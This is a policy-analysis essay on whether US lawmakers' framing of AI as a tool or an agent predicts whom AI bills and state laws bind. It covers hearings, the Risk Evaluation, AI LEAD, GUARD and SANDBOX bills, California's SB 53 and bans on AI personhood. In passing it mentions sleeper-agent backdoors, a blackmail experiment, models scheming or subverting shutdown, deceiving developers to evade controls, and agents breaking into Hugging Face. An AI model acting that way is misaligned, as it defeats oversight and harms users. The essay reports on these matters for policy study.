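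The setting helps explain these responses, since the committee exists to deal with China and the hearing's subtitle was "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Clark said of the blackmail experiment that Americans could manage such behaviour at home but not in China. Once members accept that, evidence that models may escape control becomes a reason to stay ahead of China, and chip controls are the natural way to do so. Moolenaar's proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on advanced chips and make companies tell the government when they find that someone has diverted them. It would bind companies further up the supply chain than model developers, so it fits neither side of the claim.

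Moolenaar also said that DeepSeek's technology looks neutral but is "a weapon for authoritarian control". Calling it a weapon denies that it is neutral but doesn't give it a will of its own, since whoever holds a weapon decides how to use it. Clark described "sleeper agents", models that someone has trained to behave normally until a trigger phrase makes them do something else, such as write insecure computer code. He estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to test a model for this. A sleeper agent can accurately be called an agent if one is thinking of the user, who never asked for its disposition, and a tool if one is thinking of the saboteur who planted it.

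Seth Moulton of Massachusetts did call for federal guardrails and an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions, mainly because of autonomous weapons. But he told the witnesses that American companies were already following norms "on your own" and that the concern was China. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, took the loss of control over AI very seriously, and he asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risk. Such a programme would cost the government money but might not require developers to do anything. The claim has little bearing on measures of this kind, although they are often the easiest for Congress to agree on.

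### Relief from regulation

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas fits the claim better than almost anyone at these hearings. He chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and one of its subcommittees discussed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan on 10 September 2025. In his opening statement, printed in the committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), Cruz promised to stop "nefarious uses" of AI, such as scams against the elderly, and to prevent a patchwork of burdensome regulations. He said that conduct that is illegal without AI would remain illegal with it. Cruz was treating AI as a tool, although he did not use the word in the statement.

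That week Cruz introduced the Sandbox Act, which would let AI developers and users ask the government to waive or modify regulations that hindered them. A waiver would last two years, and the company would have to agree in writing to reduce any risks to health or consumers. A general preference for lighter regulation probably explains the bill better than the idea that harm depends on the user, since that idea alone would have given Cruz less reason to ease rules for users.

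Two other opening statements that day suggest the same conclusion. Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, said that AI would help Americans if people developed, deployed and employed it "properly", and he wanted Congress to remove roadblocks. Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, said that AI could help scientists "if used properly", and she wanted clear guardrails. They described AI in nearly the same way but disagreed about regulation, as members of their parties often do.

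The Senate Judiciary Committee held another hearing that month, on the harms of chatbots. Blumenthal wanted the law to treat AI as a product, while parents described chatbots in terms that would fit a human wrongdoer. In a little over two years, Blumenthal had described AI as something that needs a nutrition label, something that might decide on its own to poison a city, and something with a manufacturer who should answer for it. Each time, he wanted to hold the companies responsible.

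On 4 June 2026, a few weeks before AI agents broke into outside systems, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing on frontier models, "agentic AI" and coding tools. "Agentic" was the industry's term for a kind of software. The witnesses included a Google executive and the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) reports that witnesses said AI had made sophisticated attacks easier for malicious people, and that they worried about Chinese efforts to copy American models. These warnings located the danger in criminals and a rival state. The witnesses recommended secure development and deployment, and better basic security in state and local government.

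### Matches and mismatches

The table lists lawmakers who gave a reasonably clear description of AI, with the rule each backed in the same hearing. An asterisk marks an implied description. The counting method is the same as for bills, so a speaker who wanted both kinds of rule counts once for each.

| Speaker | Description of AI | Rule backed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham, May 2023 | A "major tool", like a ladder | Licences for developers | Mismatch |
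| Hirono, May 2023 | A "game-changing tool" | More than rules on uses, possibly licences | Mismatch |
| Welch, May 2023 | Something bad actors will misuse* | Licences and independent tests | Mismatch |
| Hawley, May 2023 | A printing press or an atom bomb, depending on its use* | A right to sue AI companies | Mismatch |
| Klobuchar, July 2023 | A means of faking candidates and voices* | Labels on election material | Match |
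| Blumenthal, July 2023 | A machine that might act "on its own" | Licences and tests; limits on use in elections and nuclear war | One of each |
| Krishnamoorthi, June 2025 | A possible "rogue AI army" | Safety requirements for AGI; a ban on federal use of Chinese and Russian models | One of each |
| Cruz, September 2025 | Something criminals put to "nefarious uses"* | Action against fraud; waivers from regulation | Match |
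| Kennedy, May 2023 | Something a "berserk wing" might use to kill people | None | Not counted |
| Dunn, June 2025 | A computer that "could turn on me" | None | Not counted |
| *Witness:* Montgomery, May 2023 | "Just a tool" | Rules on specific uses; some disclosure by developers | One of each |
| *Witness:* Altman, May 2023 | "A tool, not a creature" | Licences for developers of powerful models | Mismatch |

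Among the eight lawmakers who backed a rule, there are four matches and six mismatches. Excluding the four implied descriptions leaves two matches and four mismatches. The claim fits the agent frame better than the tool frame, since both lawmakers who described AI as an agent and backed a rule wanted to bind developers. But four of the six who described it as a tool also wanted to bind developers.

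These totals don't measure how common each pairing is in Congress, because the sample is hand-picked. It favours well-known hearings and memorable statements, and it leaves out members who spoke about AI without describing it clearly. Six of the eight lawmakers come from a Senate hearing in May 2023 or its sequel in July, where they listened to one another and to witnesses who mostly favoured regulation. A senator's remark to a witness is also a weaker commitment than a bill. Recoding even one remark would change the totals. Someone who found no frame in Hawley's remark about the printing press would count five mismatches instead of six.

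Although the sample is hand-picked, it is enough to show that lawmakers who call AI a tool don't always leave developers alone, and that those who describe it as an agent don't always propose duties for developers. Graham called AI a tool but wanted to license its makers. Dunn feared that his computer might turn on him but proposed nothing.

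## Whom federal and state AI bills bind, and how they describe AI

Lawmakers commit themselves more firmly by sponsoring a bill than by making a remark to a witness, and a bill's drafters have to specify who must do what. The drafters may describe AI in the findings, in a definition, or in a list of the harms they want to prevent. Those passages can conflict, so whether a bill appears to describe AI as a tool or an agent may depend on which passage someone reads.

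### Formal definitions

Formal definitions are the least informative part of how bills describe AI. In the U.S. Senate, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act describes scheming machines, but it defines AI as technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". Read literally, that definition excludes machines with objectives of their own, which are among the dangers the bill would have officials test for.

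The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), Senator Cruz's bill to waive regulations, takes its definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill follows the same definition almost phrase by phrase, even though it would put new duties on developers rather than relieve companies of existing ones.

The U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced on the same day as the bill on scheming, covers systems with "human- or machine-defined objectives". The act classes AI as a product, but its definition fits a machine with its own goals better than the scheming bill's does. A researcher who classified Hawley's two bills by their definitions alone would conclude that the AI LEAD Act treats AI as an agent and the scheming bill treats it as a tool. Drafters have good reason to reuse definitions that agencies and courts already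 know how to apply, but a reused definition is poor evidence of what a sponsor thinks.

### Suing the maker

The first finding of the AI LEAD Act calls AI systems "products that shift decision-making power and responsibility away from humans". The second half of that phrase makes AI sound like an agent taking over from humans, but the rules that follow are ordinary product law. A claimant could win against a developer by showing careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. For such a defect, the developer would be liable even after taking "all possible care".

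Someone suing over a careless design would normally have to show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative. But a court could infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that defects usually cause, even if no one had identified the fault. This would matter a great deal for AI, because engineers can seldom identify which part of a model went wrong.

The bill is more lenient toward deployers. A deployer would be liable as if it were a developer when it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss a deployer from the case on request, provided that the developer was in the case, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's jurisdiction, the deployer could have to pay instead. Suppose a child is hurt in the car seat for which a shop's AI agent invented a safety certificate.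 The shop could leave the case if a solvent American developer was in court, but it might owe all the damages if the developer was bankrupt, even though the software behaved the same way.

Victims could sue individually or as a class. State attorneys general could also sue, as could the federal Attorney General, who alone could seek civil penalties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary of the bill, says that claimants would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause. They could sue even over harm that occurred before the bill became law.

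Senators also have legal reasons to call AI a "product" that don't depend on what they think AI is. According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), the word blocks the argument that AI companies have immunity under Section 230, the law that several senators blamed in 2023 for the failure to regulate social media. Another finding in the bill describes product liability as a way to act "without implicating expressive speech", apparently to answer the objection that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words.

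*Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, repeats the argument about hammers and pencils, objecting that people can use virtually any product maliciously. It suggests that Hawley would never hold gun makers liable for murders, and that the same principle should protect AI companies. But the bill would require a claimant to prove carelessness, a broken promise or a defect, as well as harm. The comparison with guns also weakens the article's case, because gun makers escape most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products under a law Congress passed in 2005 to protect them. They would hardly have needed that law if making a tool were a sufficient defence.

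### Tests without a pass mark

The Risk Evaluation Act would bind anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output). A developer who refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

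The bill describes AI as an agent most clearly in its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario". The definition covers a system that "pursues goals that are different from those intended" by its designers or operators, and one that subverts attempts to shut it down. But it also covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which would include ordinary faults, such as a program writing 600 words when its user asked for 500.

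The bill would not, however, make developers fix the problems the tests found. A company that took part and supplied the materials could release its model even if the model had schemed in every test. The department would report the results to the company, recommend safeguards and send Congress a plan for permanent rules within 360 days. The bill only asks for proposed options, "including potential nationalization", so Reason overstated the department's powers when it wrote that the department could nationalise the technology. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation comes closer to the truth in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, where he calls the bill a "federally mandated veto point". An official could delay a release by repeatedly asking for more documents, but the bill gives nobody the power to reject a model for being dangerous.

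The bill's list of incidents to test for includes a foreign enemy turning a model into a weapon, and damage to civil liberties and "healthy labor markets". A model that helps a terrorist is doing what its user wants, so the bill describes AI as a tool as well as an agent. In arguing for the bill, Hawley said in a statement quoted by FedScoop that national security, civil liberties and labour protections must not "take a back seat to AI", and in a post on X he mentioned American jobs. Neither remark mentions "scheming", a term from AI safety research and the bill's most striking description of AI. That description may therefore have come more from his co-sponsor, or from whoever advised the drafters, than from Hawley.

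Blumenthal is more likely than the bill's other sponsor to see AI as an agent. At the hearing in July 2023, he had already imagined an AI that might act "on its own" and had asked for testing. A bill's wording can thus match one sponsor's view better than another's, and a coder who assigned both sponsors an agent frame based on the text would probably be right about only one of them.

### A chatbot bill before and after committee

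The GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and minors, has two versions. Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) on 28 October 2025 with Blumenthal and four others, and later proposed a replacement text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026). Both versions would make companies check users' ages, keep minors away from AI companions (chatbots that simulate a relationship) and tell users that a chatbot is not human. Both also contain a finding that these systems "can manipulate emotions and influence behavior" in ways that exploit children's vulnerabilities.

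| | October 2025 | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| **What makes a chatbot a companion** | It "is designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | It "exhibits persistent responses suggesting affection or attachment", responds to users' emotional disclosures, or poses as a being or character |
| **Who can commit the new crimes** | Anyone who designs, develops or makes available a chatbot | Anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available |
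| **The sexual offence** | Offering a chatbot that poses a risk of soliciting minors | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexual conduct or shows them such material |
| **Whose age to check** | Users of all chatbots | Users of companions |
| **Maximum penalty** | $100,000 per offence or violation | $250,000 per offence or violation |

In both versions, the crimes require knowledge or recklessness. Roll Call reports that the Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 after an amendment that limited the age checks to companions and softened the ban on sexual conversations.

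The revision changed the definition of a companion from one based on what its designer meant it to do to one based mainly on how it behaves, which is closer to the agent frame. But it also removed the words "design" and "develop" from the criminal offences, so they now cover only the companies that offer chatbots to the public. If descriptions determined rules as the claim predicts, a move towards the agent frame should have come with more duties for developers.

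The new definition may have been chosen for ease of proof rather than because of anyone's idea of AI. A prosecutor can show how a chatbot behaves by printing out its conversations, which is much easier than proving what its designers intended. The narrower offence mainly helps a developer that supplies a model to another firm. It changes little for a company that both builds and runs its own chatbot, because that company still makes it publicly available. Still, the revision shows that senators can adjust the description of AI and the list of people bound for separate reasons, and in opposite directions.

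### Waivers and loyal agents

Cruz's SANDBOX Act would create no new duties for AI developers in general. The agency in charge of a regulation would normally have 90 days to decide on a company's request to waive it. If the agency missed the deadline, the White House science office could presume that the agency did not object. The head of that office could also request waivers without waiting for a company to apply.

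These provisions describe AI as neither a tool nor an agent. Cruz came closer to describing it as a tool when he promoted the bill. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, he warned of regimes that "use AI to control rather than to liberate", which makes the effect of AI depend on who uses it. Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI 'Sandbox' to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025) quotes his assurance that people creating or using AI would "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else". This is only partly true. The waivers would apply to agencies' rules and not the statutes behind them, but a company with a waiver could ignore a rule that its competitors had to obey.

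Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, uses the word "agent" throughout his AI AGENT Act without adopting the agent frame. *AI AGENT Act*, a one-page summary from his office, uses the software industry's sense of the word, describing an AI agent as a system that makes decisions "with minimal human oversight in service of a defined goal". It also uses the legal sense, in which the agent should act "with a duty of loyalty to their user", as a human representative would.

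Under this proposal, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, large online platforms would have to admit a user's registered AI agent on the same terms as the user. The agent would have to protect the user's data, follow instructions and avoid self-dealing. Since software can't be fined, these duties would in effect bind the company that provides the agent. Providers would register with the FTC, which could revoke their registration, and violations could lead to civil penalties for each user affected.

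Warner mainly wants to prevent commercial disloyalty. A shopping agent might send its user to an overpriced hotel because the hotel had paid the agent's provider. The software would be doing what its provider intended, so the rule does not depend on whether machines have goals. An agent that exceeds its instructions by mistake is a harder case. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. The bill does not settle who should bear that loss, although whether the machine has tendencies of its own matters most here.

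Warner published a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. He cited the break-in when he presented the bill. This fits Kingdon's theory well, since a proposal about competition and consumer trust gained a new justification. That justification was plausible because the bill contains security requirements, but the break-in can't have inspired the draft.

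### California's veto and second attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill for developers of the largest AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to switch off models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The bill's list of safety incidents included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, which is almost exactly what the agent frame describes.

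Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He added that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes a related complaint that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. These are arguments for rules based on how AI is used. Newsom had signed three such rules that year, restricting deceptive AI content in election campaigns.

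A year later, however, Newsom signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. Like SB 1047, it selects developers by the size of their models, and it takes no more account of where people deploy them, so Newsom's objection to SB 1047 can't fully explain the veto. The bills differ more in what they require of companies than in how they select them. SB 53 doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it relies mainly on publication and reporting. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, though Anthropic and Elon Musk had given it cautious support. Newsom had also been consulting researchers such as Fei-Fei Li since the veto, so he may have changed his mind on the merits. Either way, his position changed without a change in how AI was framed.

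In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature finds that AI systems developed without enough care could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Malicious use belongs to the tool frame, while loss of control suggests the agent frame. "Malfunction" is a word for products, since a thing can fail at its job without having any aims. The finding also includes the developer's lack of care as part of the cause, as Stone's theory would predict for a law that binds developers.

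According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three are stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe. The deception counts even if nobody is hurt, unless it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

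California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to issue a report with each new frontier model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, they must also send the state quarterly assessments of the risks from their internal use of models, and must not lie about catastrophic risks. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws that also bind large developers.

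The duty to assess internal use is unusual because it applies before a model has any customers. A lawmaker worried only about criminals misusing chatbots would have little reason to include it, though theft of the model or reckless use by the developer's staff could also justify it.

### Use and intent in Colorado and Texas

Laws in two other states apply regardless of a model's size. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or something similarly important, and required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since 1 January 2026, forbids people to develop or deploy AI with certain intentions, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully.

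In Stone's terms, Texas's law targets intentional harm, while Colorado's also covered inadvertent harm. A company whose hiring program rejected older applicants because it was carelessly trained could have broken Colorado's rule, but under the Texas law someone would have to show that the company meant to discriminate. Texas's focus on intent fits the description of AI as a tool.

Both laws nevertheless bind developers as well as deployers. The original claim conflates what triggers a rule with who must obey it. Colorado's legislature based its rule on use, as Newsom wanted in his veto message, and still gave duties to the companies that build the systems. A lawmaker who believes everything depends on use can do the same, since a developer can predict some uses when it designs and sells a program for them.

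### Republicans and Democrats

The sponsor's party could explain whom a bill binds better than the bill's description of AI does. Reason claims that federal bills written by Republicans tend to regulate the development and deployment of AI models, while those written by Democrats tend to target individual misuse. Its examples include Republican Senator Hawley's bills and Democratic Senator Klobuchar's demand for a right to have deepfakes removed. But the article also discusses the AI LEAD Act, which would make developers liable even though its sponsor, Durbin, is a Democrat, and every Senate bill it covers has at least one sponsor from each party.

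The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which lists selected bills, allows a rough test. The table counts bills in the tracker's sections on consumer protection and on developers and deployers, up to 3 August 2026, by the party of the sponsors listed there. It counts reintroduced and merged bills once.

| Subject | Republicans only | Democrats only | Both parties |
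|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, impersonation, forged intimate images and deceptive election material | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Chatbots, including chatbots in toys | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Developers' training data, safety duties and liability | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The parties are almost even on misuse. Republicans sponsored the only bill in the tracker that Congress has enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Democrats sponsored most of the bills on election deepfakes. The chatbot bills support Reason's claim slightly more, since those with only Republican sponsors outnumber those with only Democratic ones, but the numbers are small, and a law firm chose which bills to list. Only seven bills concern developers' training data, safety duties or liability, and three of those have sponsors from both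 parties.

The division between the parties is weak. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), or GUARD Act, had 13 Democratic and seven Republican sponsors, counting Hawley, when the committee reported it in May 2026. Republicans also disagree among themselves. Hawley wants to expose developers to lawsuits, whereas Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming has proposed giving some of them immunity. In California, Democrats wrote the frontier law and a Democrat signed it.

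Individual lawmakers also back different rules for different harms, and their choices depend more on the harm than on party. Besides the AI LEAD Act, Durbin sponsors the DEFIANCE Act, which passed the Senate in January 2026 and would let victims of forged sexual images sue the people who made or shared them. Cruz would waive regulations for AI companies, but he wrote a bill requiring parental consent before teenagers use chatbots. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* records that his committee advanced the bill with an amendment he drafted with a Democrat and a Republican.

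Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, told a hearing in June 2025 that he feared his computer could turn on him. Later that year he joined the Democrat Ted Lieu in sponsoring the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would increase penalties for people who commit financial crimes with AI. Dunn may well have worried about both dangers, but the bill targets people who misuse AI rather than AI that turns on its users.

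### Who supplies the words

The legislator named on a bill may not have written it. A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the "source" of SB 53, meaning that they proposed it. Encode also endorsed the AI LEAD Act, and its vice president for public policy said in the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement that the bill would apply to AI the standards that already govern "cars, toys, or pharmaceuticals". Encode wanted developers to be accountable and could support either description of AI, so within the same month it backed both a law about models that deceive their developers and a bill about defective products.

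Other supporters of the AI LEAD Act had a closer interest in lawsuits, as research on instrument constituencies predicts. They included the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center. The SANDBOX Act drew its support from business, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Endorsements come after drafting, however, so they can't show who wrote either bill.

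Model bills provide more direct evidence. In *People-First Chatbot Bill*, Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) offered legislators a text from three advocacy groups. They say they reused language from existing laws and bills where possible and wrote the text to survive constitutional challenges. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* promotes it with the slogan "Chatbots are products, not people" and compares chatbots to faulty airbags. Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman, has since introduced a People-First Chatbot Act in the House. If she took the text from the groups, she adopted their view of chatbots along with their rules.

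Companies also supply language for bills. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found chatbot bills in six states that closely resembled a recent Oregon law but added exemptions from liability. It reported that Google had intervened on at least three of them. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws — while pushing for loopholes*, describes technology companies trying to word state safety rules so that they exempt some key products. A company that wants an exemption can leave a bill's alarming findings alone, because the exemption depends on the definition of who must comply. Readers who looked only at how such a bill describes chatbots would miss the most important change.

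Sponsors may still believe what their bills say. Legislators choose which groups to work with, and one who finds talk of rogue machines absurd is unlikely to adopt a bill full of it. But a bill's wording is best treated as language a coalition could accept. Unscripted remarks from before the drafting began are better evidence of what a sponsor believes.

### Where the texts fall

The table sorts the texts by frame and rule. An asterisk marks a frame that the text only implies, and a bill with more than one frame or rule appears more than once.

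| | Use-based rule | Developer obligation |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool frame** | Bills against AI fraud and forgery* | Risk Evaluation Act, SB 1047 and SB 53, where they concern misuse |
| **Agent frame** | GUARD Act, both versions* | Risk Evaluation Act; SB 1047; SB 53; GUARD Act as introduced* |
| **Product frame** | AI LEAD Act, for deployers who modify or misuse a system | AI LEAD Act |

Four texts don't fit these categories. The SANDBOX Act removes duties, so it contains neither kind of rule. Warner's bill describes AI agents as representatives of their users, which isn't one of the three frames. The Colorado and Texas laws have clear triggers but no clear description of AI.

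The pairings that the claim predicts are in the top left and middle right cells, and both are well filled. But in most of these cases, a text's subject could explain both how it describes AI and whom it binds. The bills on fraud and forgery are about swindlers and forgers, and three of the four matching texts in the agent row are about frontier models (the other is the GUARD Act as introduced). The mismatches help to show whether the rule follows from the description or the subject. All three frontier texts also cover people who would use a model to build weapons or attack computer systems, and they put the duty on the developer in those cases too. Lawmakers apparently wanted to bind frontier developers whichever danger they had in mind.

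The GUARD Act is a less certain mismatch. Its findings count here as an agent frame because they describe chatbots manipulating children, which no child asked them to do. Another coder might reasonably say the findings describe a badly designed product, especially in the bill's first version, and there is no prediction for the product frame. Under either reading, it makes practical sense to bind the company that offers the chatbot, because that company has the user accounts and can check ages.

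Describing AI as an agent may affect what a law requires more than whom it binds. Lawmakers who worried only about people misusing AI could still require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report disasters. But they would have no reason to require, as SB 53 does, that a developer report being deceived by its own model even if nobody was hurt, because a neutral tool can't deceive anyone.

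## Laws that decide whether a machine is a tool, a person or a driver

Most AI bills don't explain how their description of AI relates to the duties that follow it. A few laws and bills state both what a machine is and who is responsible for it. For one of them, the drafters explained in 1999 how they got from the description to the rule.

### The electronic agent

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for American states. All but one have adopted it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The Act gives electronic contracts and signatures the same legal force as paper ones. It also covers software that does business unattended, which it calls an "electronic agent" and defines as a program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an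 action" or to respond to messages, "without review or action by an individual".

The word "agent" suggests a representative, but the drafters' official comment describes the program as "a tool of that person" who uses it. According to the comment, someone who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results "since the tool has no independent volition of its own".

Suppose a bakery's program orders flour whenever stocks run low, and a mill's program accepts the orders. Under the Act, the two programs can make a contract that binds both businesses, even if nobody at either one knew about it. The bakery can't avoid the contract by arguing that no human meant to buy flour that day, because, according to the comment, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

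Suppose the bakery's program orders 1,000 sacks when the bakery needed 100. The Act doesn't release the bakery just because the software made the error. The outcome depends on the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake, unless they had agreed on a procedure for catching errors. If the mill had agreed to query any order above 500 sacks and failed to do so, the bakery could cancel. A home baker who typed 100 instead of 10 on the mill's website could cancel even without such an agreement if the site gave her no chance to correct the error and she told the mill promptly, followed its instructions for returning the flour and hadn't used any of it.

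These rules on errors don't depend on whether a program has a will. The drafters put the loss on the mill in the first case because it was "in the best position to have avoided" the error, and they hoped the second rule would encourage businesses to add confirmation screens. Curl and Rozenshtein reason the same way about AI when they look for the cheapest way to prevent harm.

The comments also give a reason to doubt that a program's lack of a will explains even the main rule. They list three purchase orders: one that a person types, one that an employee types with the person's permission, and one that the person's computer sends automatically. The Act treats all three as the person's own. An employee has a will, so the employer must be bound for some other reason, such as having chosen to do business that way. The drafters also wanted to remove obstacles to electronic commerce, and people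 would be reluctant to trade with a program if nobody were responsible for what it agreed to.

Calling the program a tool may still matter when it departs from its instructions, because the user of a tool can't argue, as a principal can, that an agent exceeded its authority. The description would then make the user responsible for more, so it wouldn't help a company that wanted to blame its software.

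The drafters could imagine software that might not count as a "tool". They wrote in their comment that AI may one day produce programs able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts may then interpret the definition to recognise the new abilities. They didn't say who would be bound by such a program's contracts. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the Act applies to today's AI shopping agents when they buy the wrong thing. One example from the debate over Senator Warner's bill was a traveller whose agent booked a far more expensive New York hotel than she expected. If the Forum is right, she would probably have a contract with the hotel unless the law of mistake released her.

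The Act doesn't settle whether she could recover the money from the company that supplied the agent, because it covers the two sides of a transaction and leaves out the software's maker. Its examples involve businesses whose computers follow limits set in advance, so the comment could refer to "programing and use" as if the same party did both. But the traveller did not program the agent, so part of the intention that supposedly binds her came from a company that is not a party to the booking.

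### Bans on AI personhood

In law, a person is anything that can have rights and obligations of its own, which is why a corporation counts as one. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that some robots might eventually become "electronic persons". Several American states have since ruled this out, though lawmakers in the first state to do so mainly wanted to prevent rivers and animals from becoming legal persons.

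Idaho's 2022 law (Idaho Statutes, *Personhood Status*) denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". Its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, wanted to stop campaigners from protecting nature by giving it legal rights, according to AP's *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*. Utah's 2024 law (Utah Code, *Legal personhood restricted*) forbids government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for a list of things that includes AI, weather, plants and astronomical objects. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied that list. The Washington bill followed a vote in the city of Everett to give the Snohomish River legal rights.

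Neither the Idaho law nor the Utah law specifies who must pay when an AI system causes harm. The Utah Code defines personhood as including legal obligations, so a court there could not order a chatbot to pay damages. But under the ban on AI personhood, whether the user, the deployer or the developer must pay still depends on other law. Tennessee's statute, which became law in April 2026 according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, has the same gap. It excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in Tennessee's code. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) shows that the law's sponsors had mentioned robot chief executives and chatbots on election ballots.

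Representative Cody Maynard of Oklahoma connected personhood to liability when he proposed a bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status. In Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he called AI a man-made tool and said "it should not have any more rights than a hammer would". He wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on AI, and he thought the bill would also hold them responsible for what their chatbots said to children. In his comparison, the company must take the blame because a hammer can't. Jennifer Huddleston of NetChoice had used a hammer comparison in 2022 to argue for punishing users and sparing the technology.

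The bill itself may not have done all this. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026) describes it only as a ban on personhood. A separate Maynard bill would have explicitly put a duty on companies by forbidding them to offer human-like chatbots to minors. The House passed the personhood bill 94 to 2, but it stalled in the Senate along with the rest of the package, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

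### Non-sentient machines with responsible owners

Bills in Ohio and Missouri define what AI is and who is responsible for the harm it causes. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. The systems could not marry, own property, run a company or bear liability. Responsibility for any harm would fall on "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", whether or not anyone had misused it.

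Developers could also be liable for harm from a defect in design, construction or instructions, but not for a user's misuse alone. They would have to "prioritize safety mechanisms" and report incidents that caused death, serious injury or major damage. They could not excuse a harmful system by labelling it "aligned". Some of this is vague. For example, the bill states that regular risk assessments "may be required", but not who may require them. It does, however, clearly deny that AI is a person and put obligations on the companies that build it.

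The bill may make developers liable for more than its sponsor intended. It defines an "owner" as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" or otherwise has authority over an AI system. Read literally, this makes every developer an owner, liable for all harm from its system even if the system has no defect. A court would probably avoid that reading, because it would make the rule on defects almost pointless. The official *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* by Strohacker says the bill holds users liable, and developers only in some circumstances. The sponsor, Representative Thaddeus Claggett, said he did not mean to blame companies whose software is correct, according to News From The States.

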